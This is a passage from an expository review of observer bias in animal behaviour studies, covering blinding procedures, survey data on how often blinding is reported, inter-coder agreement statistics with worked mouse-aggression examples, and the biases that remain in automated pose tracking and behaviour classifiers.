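Studies without blinding find larger effects partly because researchers can select their data. Holman and colleagues point out that a researcher who knows which group each subject is in can check the results during data collection and stop once they become significant, or remove outliers that weaken the pattern. This inflates the effect even if every score is correct.

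Blinding should remove bias, but it might also add random error, for example because a blind coder has less context for interpreting an unclear movement. Random error increases the spread of the scores, which would lower d even if nobody had been biased.

If blinding adds random error and leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, then

blind d = nonblind d / √(1 + r)

where r is the variance of the added error (its standard deviation squared) divided by the variance that was already there. To reduce the effect size in the matched pairs from 1.36 to 1.07, r would have to be about 0.6. In the ant experiments it would have to be 3, so three-quarters of the variance in the blind scores would be error that the nonblind scores did not contain. Noise on that scale is hard to believe, though a smaller amount may have contributed.

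In the ant experiments, blind coding may itself have introduced errors, because ants open their jaws both to threaten and to beg for food. A coder who knows that two ants are nestmates will tend to record begging, and will often be right, while a blind coder may mistake begging for a threat. Some of the gap between the blind and non-blind experiments could therefore come from blind coders recording aggression that didn't happen. Published results can't settle this. It would take film of the same ants and a more reliable way to tell threats from begging, such as looking at what the ants did next.

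Even so, the nonblind coder's advantage is not a good reason to avoid blinding, just as knowing the temperature was not a good reason to avoid it for the coders who scored panting in cattle.

### How often researchers report blinding

In *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (2012), Gordon Burghardt and colleagues reviewed articles published in five leading animal behavior journals in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. Fewer than 10 percent reported blinding or agreement between coders. In a journal on human infant behavior, where researchers use many of the same methods, more than 80 percent did.

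Infants can't describe their own states either, so the difficulty of studying such subjects can't explain the gap. Holman and colleagues also report that papers from psychology departments or in psychology journals were more likely to use blinding than those from biology, which suggests that training and custom matter.

Kardish, Mueller and colleagues (2015), in *Blind trust in unblinded observation in Ecology, Evolution, and Behavior*, examined 492 articles published in 13 journals in early 2012. Two readers judged each article independently, discussed any disagreements, and decided that observer bias could have affected 248 of them. Only 33 of those 248 (13.3 percent) reported blinding, nine of them indirectly, for example by mentioning an experimenter who did not know the hypothesis.

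| Survey | Studies | Share reporting blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Burghardt and colleagues | 960 studies in five animal behavior journals, 1970 to 2010 | 6.3% |
| Kardish and colleagues | 248 articles open to observer bias, 2012 | 13.3% |
| Holman and colleagues, text search | 12,710 papers across the life sciences | 13.4% |
| Survey cited by Holman and colleagues | 2,220 medical experiments on animals | 24% |
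| Hirst and colleagues | Animal experiments in 31 reviews of treatments | 35% |

These percentages have different denominators. Burghardt's team included every study they sampled, even any that didn't need blinding, while Kardish and colleagues included only the vulnerable ones. If about half of the 960 animal behavior studies were vulnerable, as in Kardish's sample, 6.3 percent of all studies would be about 12.5 percent of the vulnerable ones, close to Kardish's figure.

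Practical obstacles explain only some of the missing blinding. Kardish and colleagues examined the 215 vulnerable articles that did not report blinding and judged that the work in 120 of them (56 percent) would have been easy to blind, for instance by replacing the labels on videos or samples with codes before scoring. Adding a coder who did not know the hypothesis would have raised the number to 169 (79 percent). Vulnerable articles in prestigious journals reported blinding no more often than those in other journals, and no journal had a rate above 25 percent.

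*Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited* (Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt, 2024) applied similar coding to the 2020 volumes of the same five animal behavior journals. Reporting of blinding and of agreement between coders had increased in all five, substantially in some, but was still less common than in the journal *Infancy*. Some of the increase may reflect fuller descriptions of methods rather than changes in how researchers work.

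Researchers who combine published studies seldom take blinding into account. According to Čulina and her colleagues, only 2 to 4 percent of research syntheses in ecology and evolution formally assess the risk of bias in the studies they include. In their survey of 232 researchers with experience of meta-analysis, only 12 percent correctly explained what risk of bias means, and many confused it with publication bias. The team recommends that reviewers ask five questions about every study, including whether the observer or analyst was blind.

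## Blind coding and inter-coder agreement step by step

Blinding often covers only some stages of a study. Karp, Pearl and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative study of the barriers to using blinding*, interviewed researchers about 30 animal experiments at British universities and a drug company. Two had some blinding at every stage from allocation to analysis. Three had none, although it would have been appropriate.

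A laboratory might test whether a drug makes male mice more aggressive toward strangers. It gives 20 mice the drug and 20 mice saline, and films each mouse in five short meetings with an unfamiliar mouse. Coders mark each of the 200 clips as aggressive or not. The laboratory has to hide which mice got the drug at every step, and each step has a common way of revealing it.

### Random allocation and coded labels

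A computer assigns the mice to groups at random so that the researcher can't choose. Karp and colleagues discussed an experiment in which researchers had assigned animals in poorer condition to the control group to avoid losing them during the procedure. Healthier animals in the treated group would make almost any treatment look good. Taking mice from a cage without looking isn't random either, because the ones that are easy to catch may be calmer. The assignment usually becomes biased when people can read the allocation list in advance, because someone who sees that the next mouse will get the drug can quietly swap it for another.

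Random allocation does not stop people from treating the animals differently afterward, though many of the researchers interviewed thought it was protection enough. A third person, who takes no part in testing or coding, therefore keeps the list and fills 40 syringes, each marked only with a mouse's number. Karp and colleagues give the example of an injection that does not go in completely at the first attempt. A researcher may stop there if they know the syringe contains saline, but will inject the rest if they know it contains the drug.

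Labels often reveal too much. Marking syringes "A" and "B" hides the treatment but shows which mice belong together, so one mouse with an obvious reaction reveals the treatment of its whole group. Cage cards often show the treatment, and some laboratories keep each group in its own cages to prevent dosing errors, which also reveals the grouping. An opaque syringe can hide a drug that looks different from saline, but if the drug is thicker, the person injecting it will feel the difference, so someone with no stake in the result should give the injections.

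Surgery is harder to hide because the surgeon has to know what to do. Karp and colleagues describe a solution in which an assistant opens a sealed envelope only when the real and sham operations begin to differ, so the surgeon treats every animal alike up to that point. The assistant also returns the animal to its cage so that the surgeon cannot identify it later by its location.

### Testing and filming

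The people who test, feed and check the mice should also not know which group each mouse is in, because blind coding cannot undo differences in handling.

When blinding fails in animal research, the usual cause is a visible difference between the groups. *Reporting animal research* includes an experiment in which the treated animals had seizures and another in which the two strains of mice had different coat colors. Animal welfare can also make blinding difficult. Some cancer drugs leave animals hunched for a short time. Staff may accept this in a treated animal but have to kill a control animal with the same signs, so they need to know which is which. Karp and colleagues recommend giving all the animals the same extra care where possible, such as wet food for both groups if the treatment causes weight loss. Otherwise, the team should decide in advance who will learn the groups and when.

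After filming, the third person renames and shuffles the clips to protect the scoring from bias. A coder who watches five clips of one mouse in a row may let the first influence how they score the rest, and a coder who scores all the drugged mice first may have changed scoring habits by the time they reach the others. A cage card in the frame, a date in the file name or the experimenter's voice can also reveal a mouse's group, so someone other than the coders has to check the clips for such clues.

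### Definitions, training and independent scoring

The laboratory writes its definitions before anyone starts coding. It might define "aggressive" as biting the stranger or chasing it for more than a second, which leaves fewer doubtful cases than "behaves in a hostile way." Researchers who know which mice are in which group and reword a definition halfway through can choose the wording that favors their hypothesis, so they should test the definitions on spare footage first and then leave them unchanged.

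Coders also need training. Munch, Wapstra and colleagues (2019), in *What are we measuring?*, had six novices and a professional dog handler score videos of 38 young Labradors from an Australian detection dog program. The coders received written descriptions of each behavior and watched eight clips along with the program trainers' scores. They then scored twelve more clips and had to match the trainers at least 70 percent of the time, which all of them managed after about two hours. They scored the study videos alone and in random order, and were told not to discuss them.

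Training reduces accidental differences between coders, but it can pass on the habits of whoever sets the standard. If the people who supplied the reference scores knew the group assignments, coders who learn to match them will learn their bias. Munch and colleagues also found that novices who agreed well with each other did not always agree with the independent expert.

Next, at least two coders score the same clips, or a random sample of them, without consulting each other. This exposes the errors of a single coder. Coders usually lose their independence by talking to each other. They have to calculate their agreement before they settle disagreements by discussion, or the figure will be too high. Coders may also be more careful when they know that someone is checking. In *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, which involved observing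 teachers of young children, a second observer joined at least 30 percent of the sessions, and the main observer did not know in advance which ones.

### Analysis before the labels are opened

An analyst has to decide what to do about missing scores, outliers and unusual distributions, and each decision can make a difference between groups look larger or smaller. Blinding the analyst guards against choosing the options that favor the expected result. The third person gives the analyst the data with the groups renamed "X" and "Y". The third person reveals which group had the drug only after the analyst has made all the decisions and recorded them in writing or in a script.

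The analyst should combine each mouse's five clips into one number, because 100 clips from 20 mice are not 100 independent results.

Renaming the groups hides which one scored higher but not the size of the difference. An analyst who wants a significant result in either direction can still try several methods and keep the one that gives it. Karp and colleagues therefore recommend renaming the groups and also using an analyst from outside the team. A stronger method is to add a different hidden number to all the scores in each group so that the group averages are equal. The analyst can then see how the scores are distributed within each group but not the original difference between the averages.

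### Asking coders to guess the group

To find out whether the blinding worked, the laboratory can ask the coders to guess which mice received the drug. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, measure success as a difference between two rates. For the mice it would be:

index = share of drug clips guessed as "drug" − share of saline clips guessed as "drug"

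A coder who guesses "drug" for 90 percent of the clips in both groups has an index of zero, since the guesses don't depend on the true group. Petroff and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which 33 of the 44 patients given real acupuncture and 36 of the 45 given a sham treatment guessed that they had received the real one. The index is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, so the blinding worked, even though most patients believed they had received the real treatment.

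Petroff and colleagues recommend not offering "I don't know" as an answer, because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In one trial of a heart procedure, 29 percent of patients chose it at one site and 72 percent at another. One of the coders in *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* gave this answer for every participant. That coder may have been perfectly blind or unwilling to guess.

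Correct guesses do not always mean there was a leak. If the drug really makes mice fight, a coder who expects this can guess the groups from the fights alone. The CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials no longer require reports on the success of blinding, because nobody can tell whether an effective treatment revealed the groups or knowledge of the groups produced the effect. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that dropping the requirement makes it harder to learn how expectations shape results.

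Petroff and colleagues suggest asking people to guess the treatment before it has had time to work. Coders see the mice only after the drug has taken effect, but the laboratory could ask them to guess from footage shot before the stranger enters the cage. An accurate guess would then suggest that the coder had noticed something other than the fighting, such as a visible side effect or a cage card.

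### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two coders have now scored the 200 clips independently.

| | Coder B: aggressive | Coder B: not aggressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: aggressive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Coder A: not aggressive | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of clips that both coders scored the same. Here it is (40 + 130) / 200, or 0.85.

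Some of that agreement would occur even if the coders never looked at the clips. Coder A chose "aggressive" for 30 percent of the clips and coder B for 25 percent. If they had picked clips at random at those rates, both would have chosen "aggressive" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the clips and "not aggressive" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.075 + 0.525 = 0.60.

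Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no natural threshold in between. A kappa of 0.625 is "moderate" on the scale used in *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* but "substantial" on the one used in *Assessing the micro-scale environment using Google Street View*.

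Kappa can be very low when a behavior is rare. Suppose two coders agree that 2 clips show aggression and 168 do not, and each marks 15 clips as aggressive that the other marks as nonaggressive. They agree on 85 percent of the clips, but chance alone would give them 84 percent, so kappa is only 0.04. The low kappa is fair, since the coders almost never agreed on which clips showed aggression. But it is a poor measure of how well they recognized calm mice, so researchers often report percent agreement as well.

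Coders can also agree on totals without agreeing on any event. *The Greatest Show (Birds) on Earth*, a study of zoo birds, divided the smaller of two observers' counts by the larger and found an average agreement of 85.9 percent. By that method, two observers who each recorded 20 bouts of grooming would score 100 percent even if they had recorded 20 different bouts. Agreement on totals is good enough if the study uses only the totals, but it does not show that the observers used the same definition.

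### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For two coders and two categories with no missing scores, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version. The mouse study has 400 scores, of which 110 are "aggressive" and 290 are "not aggressive", and the coders disagree on 30 clips:

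alpha = 1 − (400 − 1) × 30 / (290 × 110) = 0.625

Alpha matches kappa to three decimals here because the two coders used "aggressive" at similar rates. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, while alpha pools both coders' scores.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa can therefore rise when one coder systematically assigns some score more often than the other. If all 30 disagreements had been clips that only coder A called aggressive, kappa would have been 0.634, slightly higher than before, while alpha would have stayed at 0.625. The difference is small here, but the objection matters because a biased coder would produce this kind of one-sided disagreement.

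Alpha also accepts any number of coders, missing scores and ordered categories. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner", with some scores missing. Alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

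### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits measurements and ratings on a numerical scale, such as a dog's boldness from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the animals:

ICC = variance between animals / (variance between animals + variance between coders + random error)

Some versions leave out the variance between coders and measure only consistency. Suppose one coder gives five dogs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, and another gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The coders rank the dogs identically, so their consistency is 1. Their absolute agreement is only 0.83, because the second coder always gives one point more. This does no harm if both coders score every dog. If one scores the treated dogs and the other the controls, the extra point becomes a false difference between the groups.

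Researchers sometimes choose a version of the ICC without a good reason. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)* compared interviewers' assessments of personality disorders using the consistency version because the data were mostly continuous. Continuous data are a reason to use an ICC, but not to prefer consistency over absolute agreement.

An ICC may also describe the average of several coders instead of a single one. Munch and colleagues report an average of 0.86 for their six novices, which applies to the six scores combined. For one novice working alone, the corresponding figure is much lower:

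single-coder ICC = 0.86 / (6 − 5 × 0.86) ≈ 0.51

A laboratory that read the 0.86 and hired one novice would get much less reliable scores than it expected.

| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | As a supplement to the others, especially when one category is rare |
| Cohen's kappa | Two coders and unordered categories (a weighted version exists for ordered ones) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of coders, missing scores, and categories, ranks or numbers |
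| Intraclass correlation | Measurements and ratings on a numerical scale |

### Why agreement cannot replace blinding

Suppose the drug has no effect. In each group of 100 clips, 25 are clearly aggressive, 65 are clearly not, and 10 are doubtful. Two coders know which group each clip comes from and expect the drug to cause fighting. Both count the ten doubtful clips of drugged mice as aggressive and the ten doubtful clips of saline mice as not aggressive. They report aggression in 35 percent of the drug clips and 25 percent of the saline clips. The difference comes entirely from their expectations, but the coders agree on all 200 clips, so their kappa and alpha are both 1.

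Now suppose two blind coders score the same clips. Each counts half of the doubtful clips in each group as aggressive, but not always the same ones, so they disagree on about ten. Both report aggression in 30 percent of clips in each group, so they correctly find no difference. Their kappa is only 0.88, so a reader who judged the two studies by agreement alone would trust the wrong one.

Agreement falls when coders make different mistakes, but not when they all make the same one. Written definitions and joint training can cause such shared mistakes. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that training may improve agreement while reducing accuracy.

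Breaking down the disagreements by group helps a little. If coder A knows the groups and coder B does not, the clips that only A calls aggressive will mostly come from drugged mice. If both know the groups, there may be no disagreements to examine.

### Coder drift

Coders can gradually change how they apply a definition, often without noticing. After watching a hundred fights, a coder may stop counting a light nip as a bite. If the drugged mice come first and the control mice later, this drift creates a difference between the groups. Shuffling the clips spreads the change over both groups, so it adds noise instead of bias.

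Laboratories look for drift by checking agreement more than once. In *More than a simple fixed action pattern*, a study of yawning in drills (a species of monkey), four coders rechecked their agreement about every 35 hours of video. For aggressive interactions, each pair's kappa changed by less than 0.05 from beginning to end. This is good evidence that the coders did not drift apart, but all four could have drifted in the same direction.

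To detect shared drift, coders have to score old material again. In the study of human-animal interaction mentioned above, coders scored 30 videos and then scored them again two weeks later. Researchers can also mix clips with known reference scores into later batches.

Drift can affect one behavior and not another. In *Good role models?*, researchers coded videos of parents brushing their teeth. A second, blinded coder checked ten random videos, which revealed drift in the person who had coded the brushing movements. That person had agreed almost perfectly with a colleague on how long the brush touched the teeth (ICC above 0.999). High agreement on an easy measurement therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on a harder one.

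### Guidelines and journal policies

Item 5 of the ARRIVE 2.0 guidelines covers blinding and belongs to the "Essential 10", the minimum that every paper on an animal experiment should report. If researchers did not use blinding at one of the four stages, they should say so and explain why. More than a thousand journals recommend the guidelines. According to *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, reports of veterinary trials should also avoid "single-blind" and "double-blind", which have no standard meaning, and name the people who did not know which animals were in which group.

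In 2015, the journal *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology* began requiring authors to state in their methods section whether they had used blinded methods. It also added a question about blinding to the form that reviewers fill out. The editors do not accept or reject papers based on blinding alone, because blinding is impossible in some studies and they did not want to burden researchers unnecessarily.

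Such policies may change what researchers disclose more than what they do. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* compared papers on live animals from before and after the Nature journals tightened their reporting rules. The share reporting that the researchers were blind during allocation or outcome assessment rose from 4 to 22.8 percent. After the change, 63 percent discussed blinding in some way, but a paper could comply by stating that there had been none. Such statements are still useful to readers, who previously could not tell whether a study had used blinding if the paper didn't mention it.

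### Why researchers do not blind

The researchers who spoke to Karp and colleagues gave mostly practical reasons for not blinding. They worked alone, or their colleagues were too busy to fill coded syringes. They feared that a mistake by the person keeping the list would be found only at the end, wasting weeks of work and the animals' lives. Some worried that involving others would cause authorship disputes. Computer systems displayed the groups on the page where researchers entered their measurements. An individual scientist cannot easily change such a system, so Karp and colleagues address part of their advice to the managers of animal facilities.

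Others doubted that blinding mattered for their kind of experiment, especially when the measurement was a count. Karp and colleagues respond with a well-known experiment in which extremely diluted antibodies seemed to activate immune cells, as homeopathy would predict. The effect disappeared when the people counting the cells were blind.

In the survey by Tuyttens and colleagues, 39 delegates answered before the workshop and 51 afterward. They rated blinding the most effective way to reduce bias in their own research but considered it much less feasible. They rated objective methods and clear definitions nearly as effective and easier to use. The delegates also doubted that analysts could be kept blind, which surprised Tuyttens and colleagues because blinding analysts is almost always possible.

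After the workshop, the delegates rated all the methods 6.8 percent more feasible on average. The workshop did not make any method easier, so part of the obstacle may have been not knowing how to use them. But the second group had chosen to attend, and only 14 people answered both times, so the change may partly reflect who took part.

### When blinding is impossible

Researchers can usually blind at least one step of a study. A tester who sees a mouse having a seizure cannot be blind, but a different person can still analyze the data without knowing the groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* similarly notes that in clinical trials, the people who assess the outcome can often be blinded even if patients and doctors know the treatment.

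Pathologists, who look for disease in tissue samples, often object to blinding on the grounds that they need to know which group each sample comes from to recognize what is abnormal. Karp and colleagues describe two assessments of the same slides from a study of whether a substance causes cancer. The researchers who did not mention blinding attributed 23 types of tumor to the substance, and the blind researchers attributed none. The two teams may also have differed in other ways, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. An international group of pathologists has proposed a compromise for new kinds of study. The pathologist first examines all the slides with full information to decide what counts as abnormal, then scores the subtle or borderline cases again without knowing the groups.

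If the coder cannot be blind, Tuyttens and colleagues recommend first removing as much judgment as possible from the scoring. Researchers should turn to weaker methods, such as balancing coders with opposite expectations across the groups, only if that fails. In the mouse study, a coder who expects the drug to increase fighting and one who expects it to reduce fighting could each score half of each group. Their biases would cancel out only if they were equally strong, which nobody would know.

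Another option is a coder who does not know the hypothesis and so, even if they can see that the groups differ, does not know which difference the researchers hope to find. Assistants are not always a good choice, since they often know what their supervisor expects and may want to please. The researchers who could not hide the coat colors of their mice used video tracking software for one test of social behavior. Another test needed manual scoring, so they used a person who knew nothing about the questions behind the study.

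## What automated tracking removes from observer bias and what it leaves

Researchers who cannot hide an animal's group from a coder often let software do the scoring. Goodwin and Golden (2024), in *Keeping it simple*, describe this as a move from "subjective behavioral observation to objective behavioral definition". Software has no hypothesis and does not get tired. But people still choose the examples it learns from, set its thresholds, name its categories and decide which results to compare. Their expectations can influence each choice.

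In most systems, one program finds the animal's body parts in every frame of video, another uses their positions to label behaviors such as rearing or attack, and a researcher then compares the groups.

### Locating body parts

In pose estimation, a person marks points such as the nose, ears and base of the tail on a sample of frames, and a neural network learns to place the same points on the rest. DeepLabCut, released in 2018, needs only about 50 to 200 labeled frames. SLEAP does the same and can follow several animals at once. Bhola, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Does advancement in marker-less pose-estimation mean more quality research?*, reviewed 67 papers on rodents. Of the 37 that applied pose estimation to experiments, 30 used DeepLabCut, so a systematic error in that program would affect most of those 37 in the same way.

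With automated tracking, coders no longer have to judge where an animal was or how far it moved. The cleanest way to check these measurements is against a physical sensor. In *Multimodal dataset linking wide‐field calcium imaging to behavior changes*, a sensor recorded the position of a lever that mice pulled, while DeepLabCut tracked the lever's tip on video. The two records had an average correlation of 0.98 across 356 sessions. Coders' expectations could not have produced that match, though a rigid lever is easier to track than a mouse.

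Software that tracks a mouse's body is usually checked against positions marked by people. In *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis*, Segalin, Williams and colleagues (2021) had five people mark the same body points on 15,000 frames from each of two cameras, and treated the median position as correct. In the overhead view, 86 percent of the human marks and 92 percent of the software's fell within 5 millimeters of the median. In the front view, where one mouse often hides the other, the figures were 52 percent for people and 67 percent for the software. The team used only the overhead view to score behavior.

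A tracking error, such as a slightly misplaced nose, favors neither group if it is the same in both. But a network trained mostly on healthy controls can misplace points on treated animals that hunch or wear a cable. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the frames they label evenly across groups. *Divergent behavioral strategies in Wistar and Wistar-Kyoto rats in a naturalistic task* used 20 labeled frames from each of eight videos, one for every combination of sex, strain and arm of the experiment. The average error was 4.6 pixels on the training frames and 7.4 on frames the network had not trained on. An overall average can hide a larger error in one strain, so laboratories should calculate the error for each group.

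Tracking networks also lose accuracy on unfamiliar animals. In *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019), researchers trained networks on ten horses and tested them on others. Networks trained from scratch and networks first trained on a large general image collection did equally well on the familiar horses, but those trained from scratch did worse on the new ones. A laboratory that tests its network only on animals from the training videos would miss this loss of accuracy.

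*Leptin deficiency-caused behavioral change* compares very obese mice with normal ones. Tracking with both DeepLabCut and EthoVision, a commercial program, showed significant differences in distance traveled and speed, so the differences are unlikely to come from a quirk in how one program handles an unusual body shape.

### Turning positions into behavior by fixed rules

The simplest way to turn tracked positions into behavior scores is a written rule. In *A prefrontal–bed nucleus pathway controls aversive memory specificity independently of glucocorticoids*, a rat counted as freezing if its head, center and tail base stayed still for two seconds, with a tolerance of 5 pixels. The rule gives the same movement the same score whichever group the rat belongs to, and other researchers can apply it to the same video.

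Someone still has to choose how much movement the software will tolerate when it scores an animal as freezing. If frightened control animals tremble by 6 pixels and equally frightened treated animals by 4, a tolerance of 5 pixels counts only the treated animals as freezing, while a tolerance of 7 counts both groups. A researcher who tries several tolerances and keeps the one that gives the expected difference replaces scoring bias with selection bias, even though every score follows the rule exactly. In *Heterogeneous plasticity of amygdala interneurons in associative learning and extinction*, a person checked the automated immobility scores against the video. Such a check can catch a badly chosen threshold, but it works best on recordings that play no part in the group comparison.

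The choice of software can also decide whether a result is significant. In *Deep learning-based behavioral analysis reaches human accuracy*, Sturman, von Ziegler and colleagues (2020) scored the same animals in several ways. One experiment compared mice raised in stable groups with mice that got new cage mates twice a week. Another compared untreated mice with mice given yohimbine, a drug that causes anxiety, by counting how often the mice in each group dipped their heads over the edge of a raised maze.

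| Comparison | Scoring method | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance traveled, stable or changing cage mates | DeepLabCut | 0.004 (corrected) |
| | Infrared beams | 0.053 (corrected) |
| Head dips, yohimbine or no drug | Human coder | 0.004 |
| | DeepLabCut with a fixed rule | 0.009 |
| | EthoVision | 0.064 |

Sturman and colleagues concluded that the infrared system had missed a real difference, and calculated that detecting it reliably would take 60 animals per group with that system and 20 with DeepLabCut. They are probably right, since a small movement that breaks another beam can shift the system's estimate of where the mouse is. But finding an expected effect is poor evidence that a method is accurate, because a laboratory that tried all its programs and kept the one that "worked" would be selecting results. Better evidence is that DeepLabCut's head-dip counts correlated more closely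 with human counts than EthoVision's did (0.92 against 0.82).

### Classifiers trained on human labels

When a behavior is too complicated for a simple rule, coders can mark it in sample videos, and a program called a classifier learns which postures and movements go with their labels. Sturman and colleagues had three coders label rearing in 20 ten-minute videos. They trained a classifier on 19 videos and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every video. The classifiers' labels matched the coders' on 86 percent of frames, and their counts of rears did not differ significantly from the coders' counts. Both commercial systems miscounted rears against the wall.

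The three coders had trained together and agreed on definitions in advance, and anyone whose scores differed greatly had to retrain and rescore the videos. This is good practice, but it probably made them agree more than coders from different laboratories would.

A classifier gives the same video the same score every time, which removes fatigue and coder drift but not the habits of the person who labeled its training examples. Segalin and colleagues gave eight experienced coders written definitions of attack, mounting and close investigation, and had them score the same ten videos. Two coders marked much longer bouts of some behaviors, and the team left those coders out of further analysis. The other six disagreed about when a behavior started, when investigation turned into attack, and whether two bouts in quick succession counted as one.

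At least ten months later, all eight coders scored two of the videos again. For attack and close investigation, they agreed more with their own earlier scores than with each other's, so the differences between coders came from stable personal styles and not just noise.

Classifiers trained on several people's labels were less accurate than those trained on one person's, so the team trained MARS on about seven hours of video labeled by a single coder. MARS matched that coder about as well as the other humans did on attack and close investigation, and slightly less well on mounting. Dropping the two unusual coders from the comparison made the human standard harder to meet, which counts in the software's favor. But a laboratory that uses MARS as supplied also adopts that one coder's judgment of when an attack begins.

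To make these personal styles visible, Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*, generated a short program for each of nine experts who had labeled the same mouse videos. Each program predicted the expert's labels from one or two measurements, such as the distance between one mouse's nose and the other's body, and showed how much weight it gave to each moment before and after a frame. Two laboratories could compare such programs to see why their definitions of aggression differ.

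Classifiers trained by different people can disagree even on simple behaviors. In *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS), a genetics-informed, end-to-end advanced behavioral phenotyping platform*, two experts in one laboratory each trained classifiers for left and right turns. Frame-by-frame agreement between the classifiers had a kappa of only 0.64 for left turns and 0.65 for right. One expert had marked each turn as starting a few frames earlier and ending later. The classifiers mostly found the same turns, so the disagreement would affect a count of turns less than a measure of how long they last.

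"Human-level" accuracy can mean very different things. *Mouse Lockbox Dataset* (2025) reports that, on a large collection of mouse videos with 13 behaviors, human coders agreed with each other 70 percent of the time and software agreed with them 61 percent of the time. Accuracy also depends on the program. *OpenLabCluster* compares methods for recognizing eight behaviors of mice in their home cage, and their accuracy ranged from 61 to 86 percent with the same 2,856 labeled segments.

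Percent accuracy, like percent agreement, is misleading when a behavior is rare. In *Rapid, open-source, and automated quantification of the head twitch response*, head twitches took up about 0.1 percent of the training frames, so a program that never reported a twitch would be right on about 99.9 percent of them. The researchers had a second person label the training videos again to check that the result did not depend on who labeled them.

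Splitting the labeling between people carries the same risk as giving each coder a different group to score. For *DeepEthoProfile*, which recognizes behavior in black mice and white mice, two biologists each labeled half of the recordings. If one person in such a split labels mostly black mice and the other mostly white mice, the classifier can learn differences in how the two people label as if they were differences between the strains.

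More elaborate programs are not always better. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (Chen, 2026) compared seven networks that learn their own summaries of animal movement with a simple list of measurements, such as the distance between two mice and the speed of each. On videos related to the MARS data, a basic classifier using 23 such measurements scored 80.1 out of 100, while one of the leading networks scored 75.9. Only HiDRA, a network built for pairs of mice, did better, at 83.2, and it fell well behind on groups of three mice. Chen fixed the list of measurements before seeing any test scores, so it could not be adjusted to improve them. Plain measurements also let readers see what information the classifier uses.

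### When the coder who labels the examples knows the groups

A coder's personal style does not favor either group if the same classifier scores every animal. The more serious risk is that the coder who labeled the training clips knew which mice were treated and called more of the doubtful clips aggressive when they showed those mice.

If a classifier trained on these labels receives only the animals' postures, and the doubtful postures look alike in both groups, it has to treat them alike, and the false difference disappears. But if the treated mice wear a visible cap, or the drug makes them hunch, the classifier can learn to count doubtful clips as aggression whenever the cap or the hunch is present. It will then repeat the coder's bias on new videos, even if everyone who uses it is blind to the treatment.

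### Segments that no coder defined

Unsupervised programs learn without human labels. MoSeq, which originally used a depth camera, divides a mouse's movement into short recurring pieces called syllables, such as a turn or the start of rearing up. Keypoint-MoSeq does the same with tracked body points. Since no coder supplies a list of behaviors, a researcher's expectation of aggression cannot shape the definitions.

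The researcher still makes choices that affect the segments. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, describe several:

- **Timescale.** A setting chosen by the user controls how readily one syllable gives way to the next. In fruit flies, the program divided a fast walk into six phases at one setting and treated the whole stride as a single movement at another.
- **Input.** Overhead tracking produced about 25 syllables and a depth camera about 50. Tracking in three dimensions split one kind of rear into six.
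- **Run.** The program gives slightly different results each time it starts from a different random point. The team developed a score that favors the most typical run, so that users need not choose by looking at the results.

Tracking errors can also look like behavior. The points that software places on a motionless mouse jump slightly from frame to frame, by roughly as much as human labelers disagree about where the points belong. The original MoSeq counted these jumps as new movements, so Weinreb and colleagues built keypoint-MoSeq, which estimates the tracking error separately. It divides behavior into pieces of about 400 milliseconds, compared with 33 to 100 for three other programs. When the team checked the boundaries between pieces against motion sensors on the animals' heads, keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries best matched sudden changes in movement. This is stronger evidence than agreement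 with human labels, because the sensor readings do not depend on a coder's idea of what a behavior is.

Researchers sometimes tune one program so that its output resembles another's. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, a study of mice with Alzheimer's-like disease, set keypoint-MoSeq's timescale so that its segments would be about as long as those from a rival program, VAME. This makes the outputs easier to compare, but the segments' similar length is then not evidence that either program has found the natural units of behavior.

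Someone also has to name the segments, and if they know that segment 12 is more common in stressed mice, they may call it "fearful crouching" instead of "pausing". In *Stress-induced despair behavior develops independently of the Ahr-RORγt axis*, VAME sorted every frame into one of 35 segments, and blinded researchers named them.

### Comparing the groups

Software often produces many more measurements than a human coder would. If a laboratory compares two groups on 35 segments that do not really differ, and treats the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

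1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83

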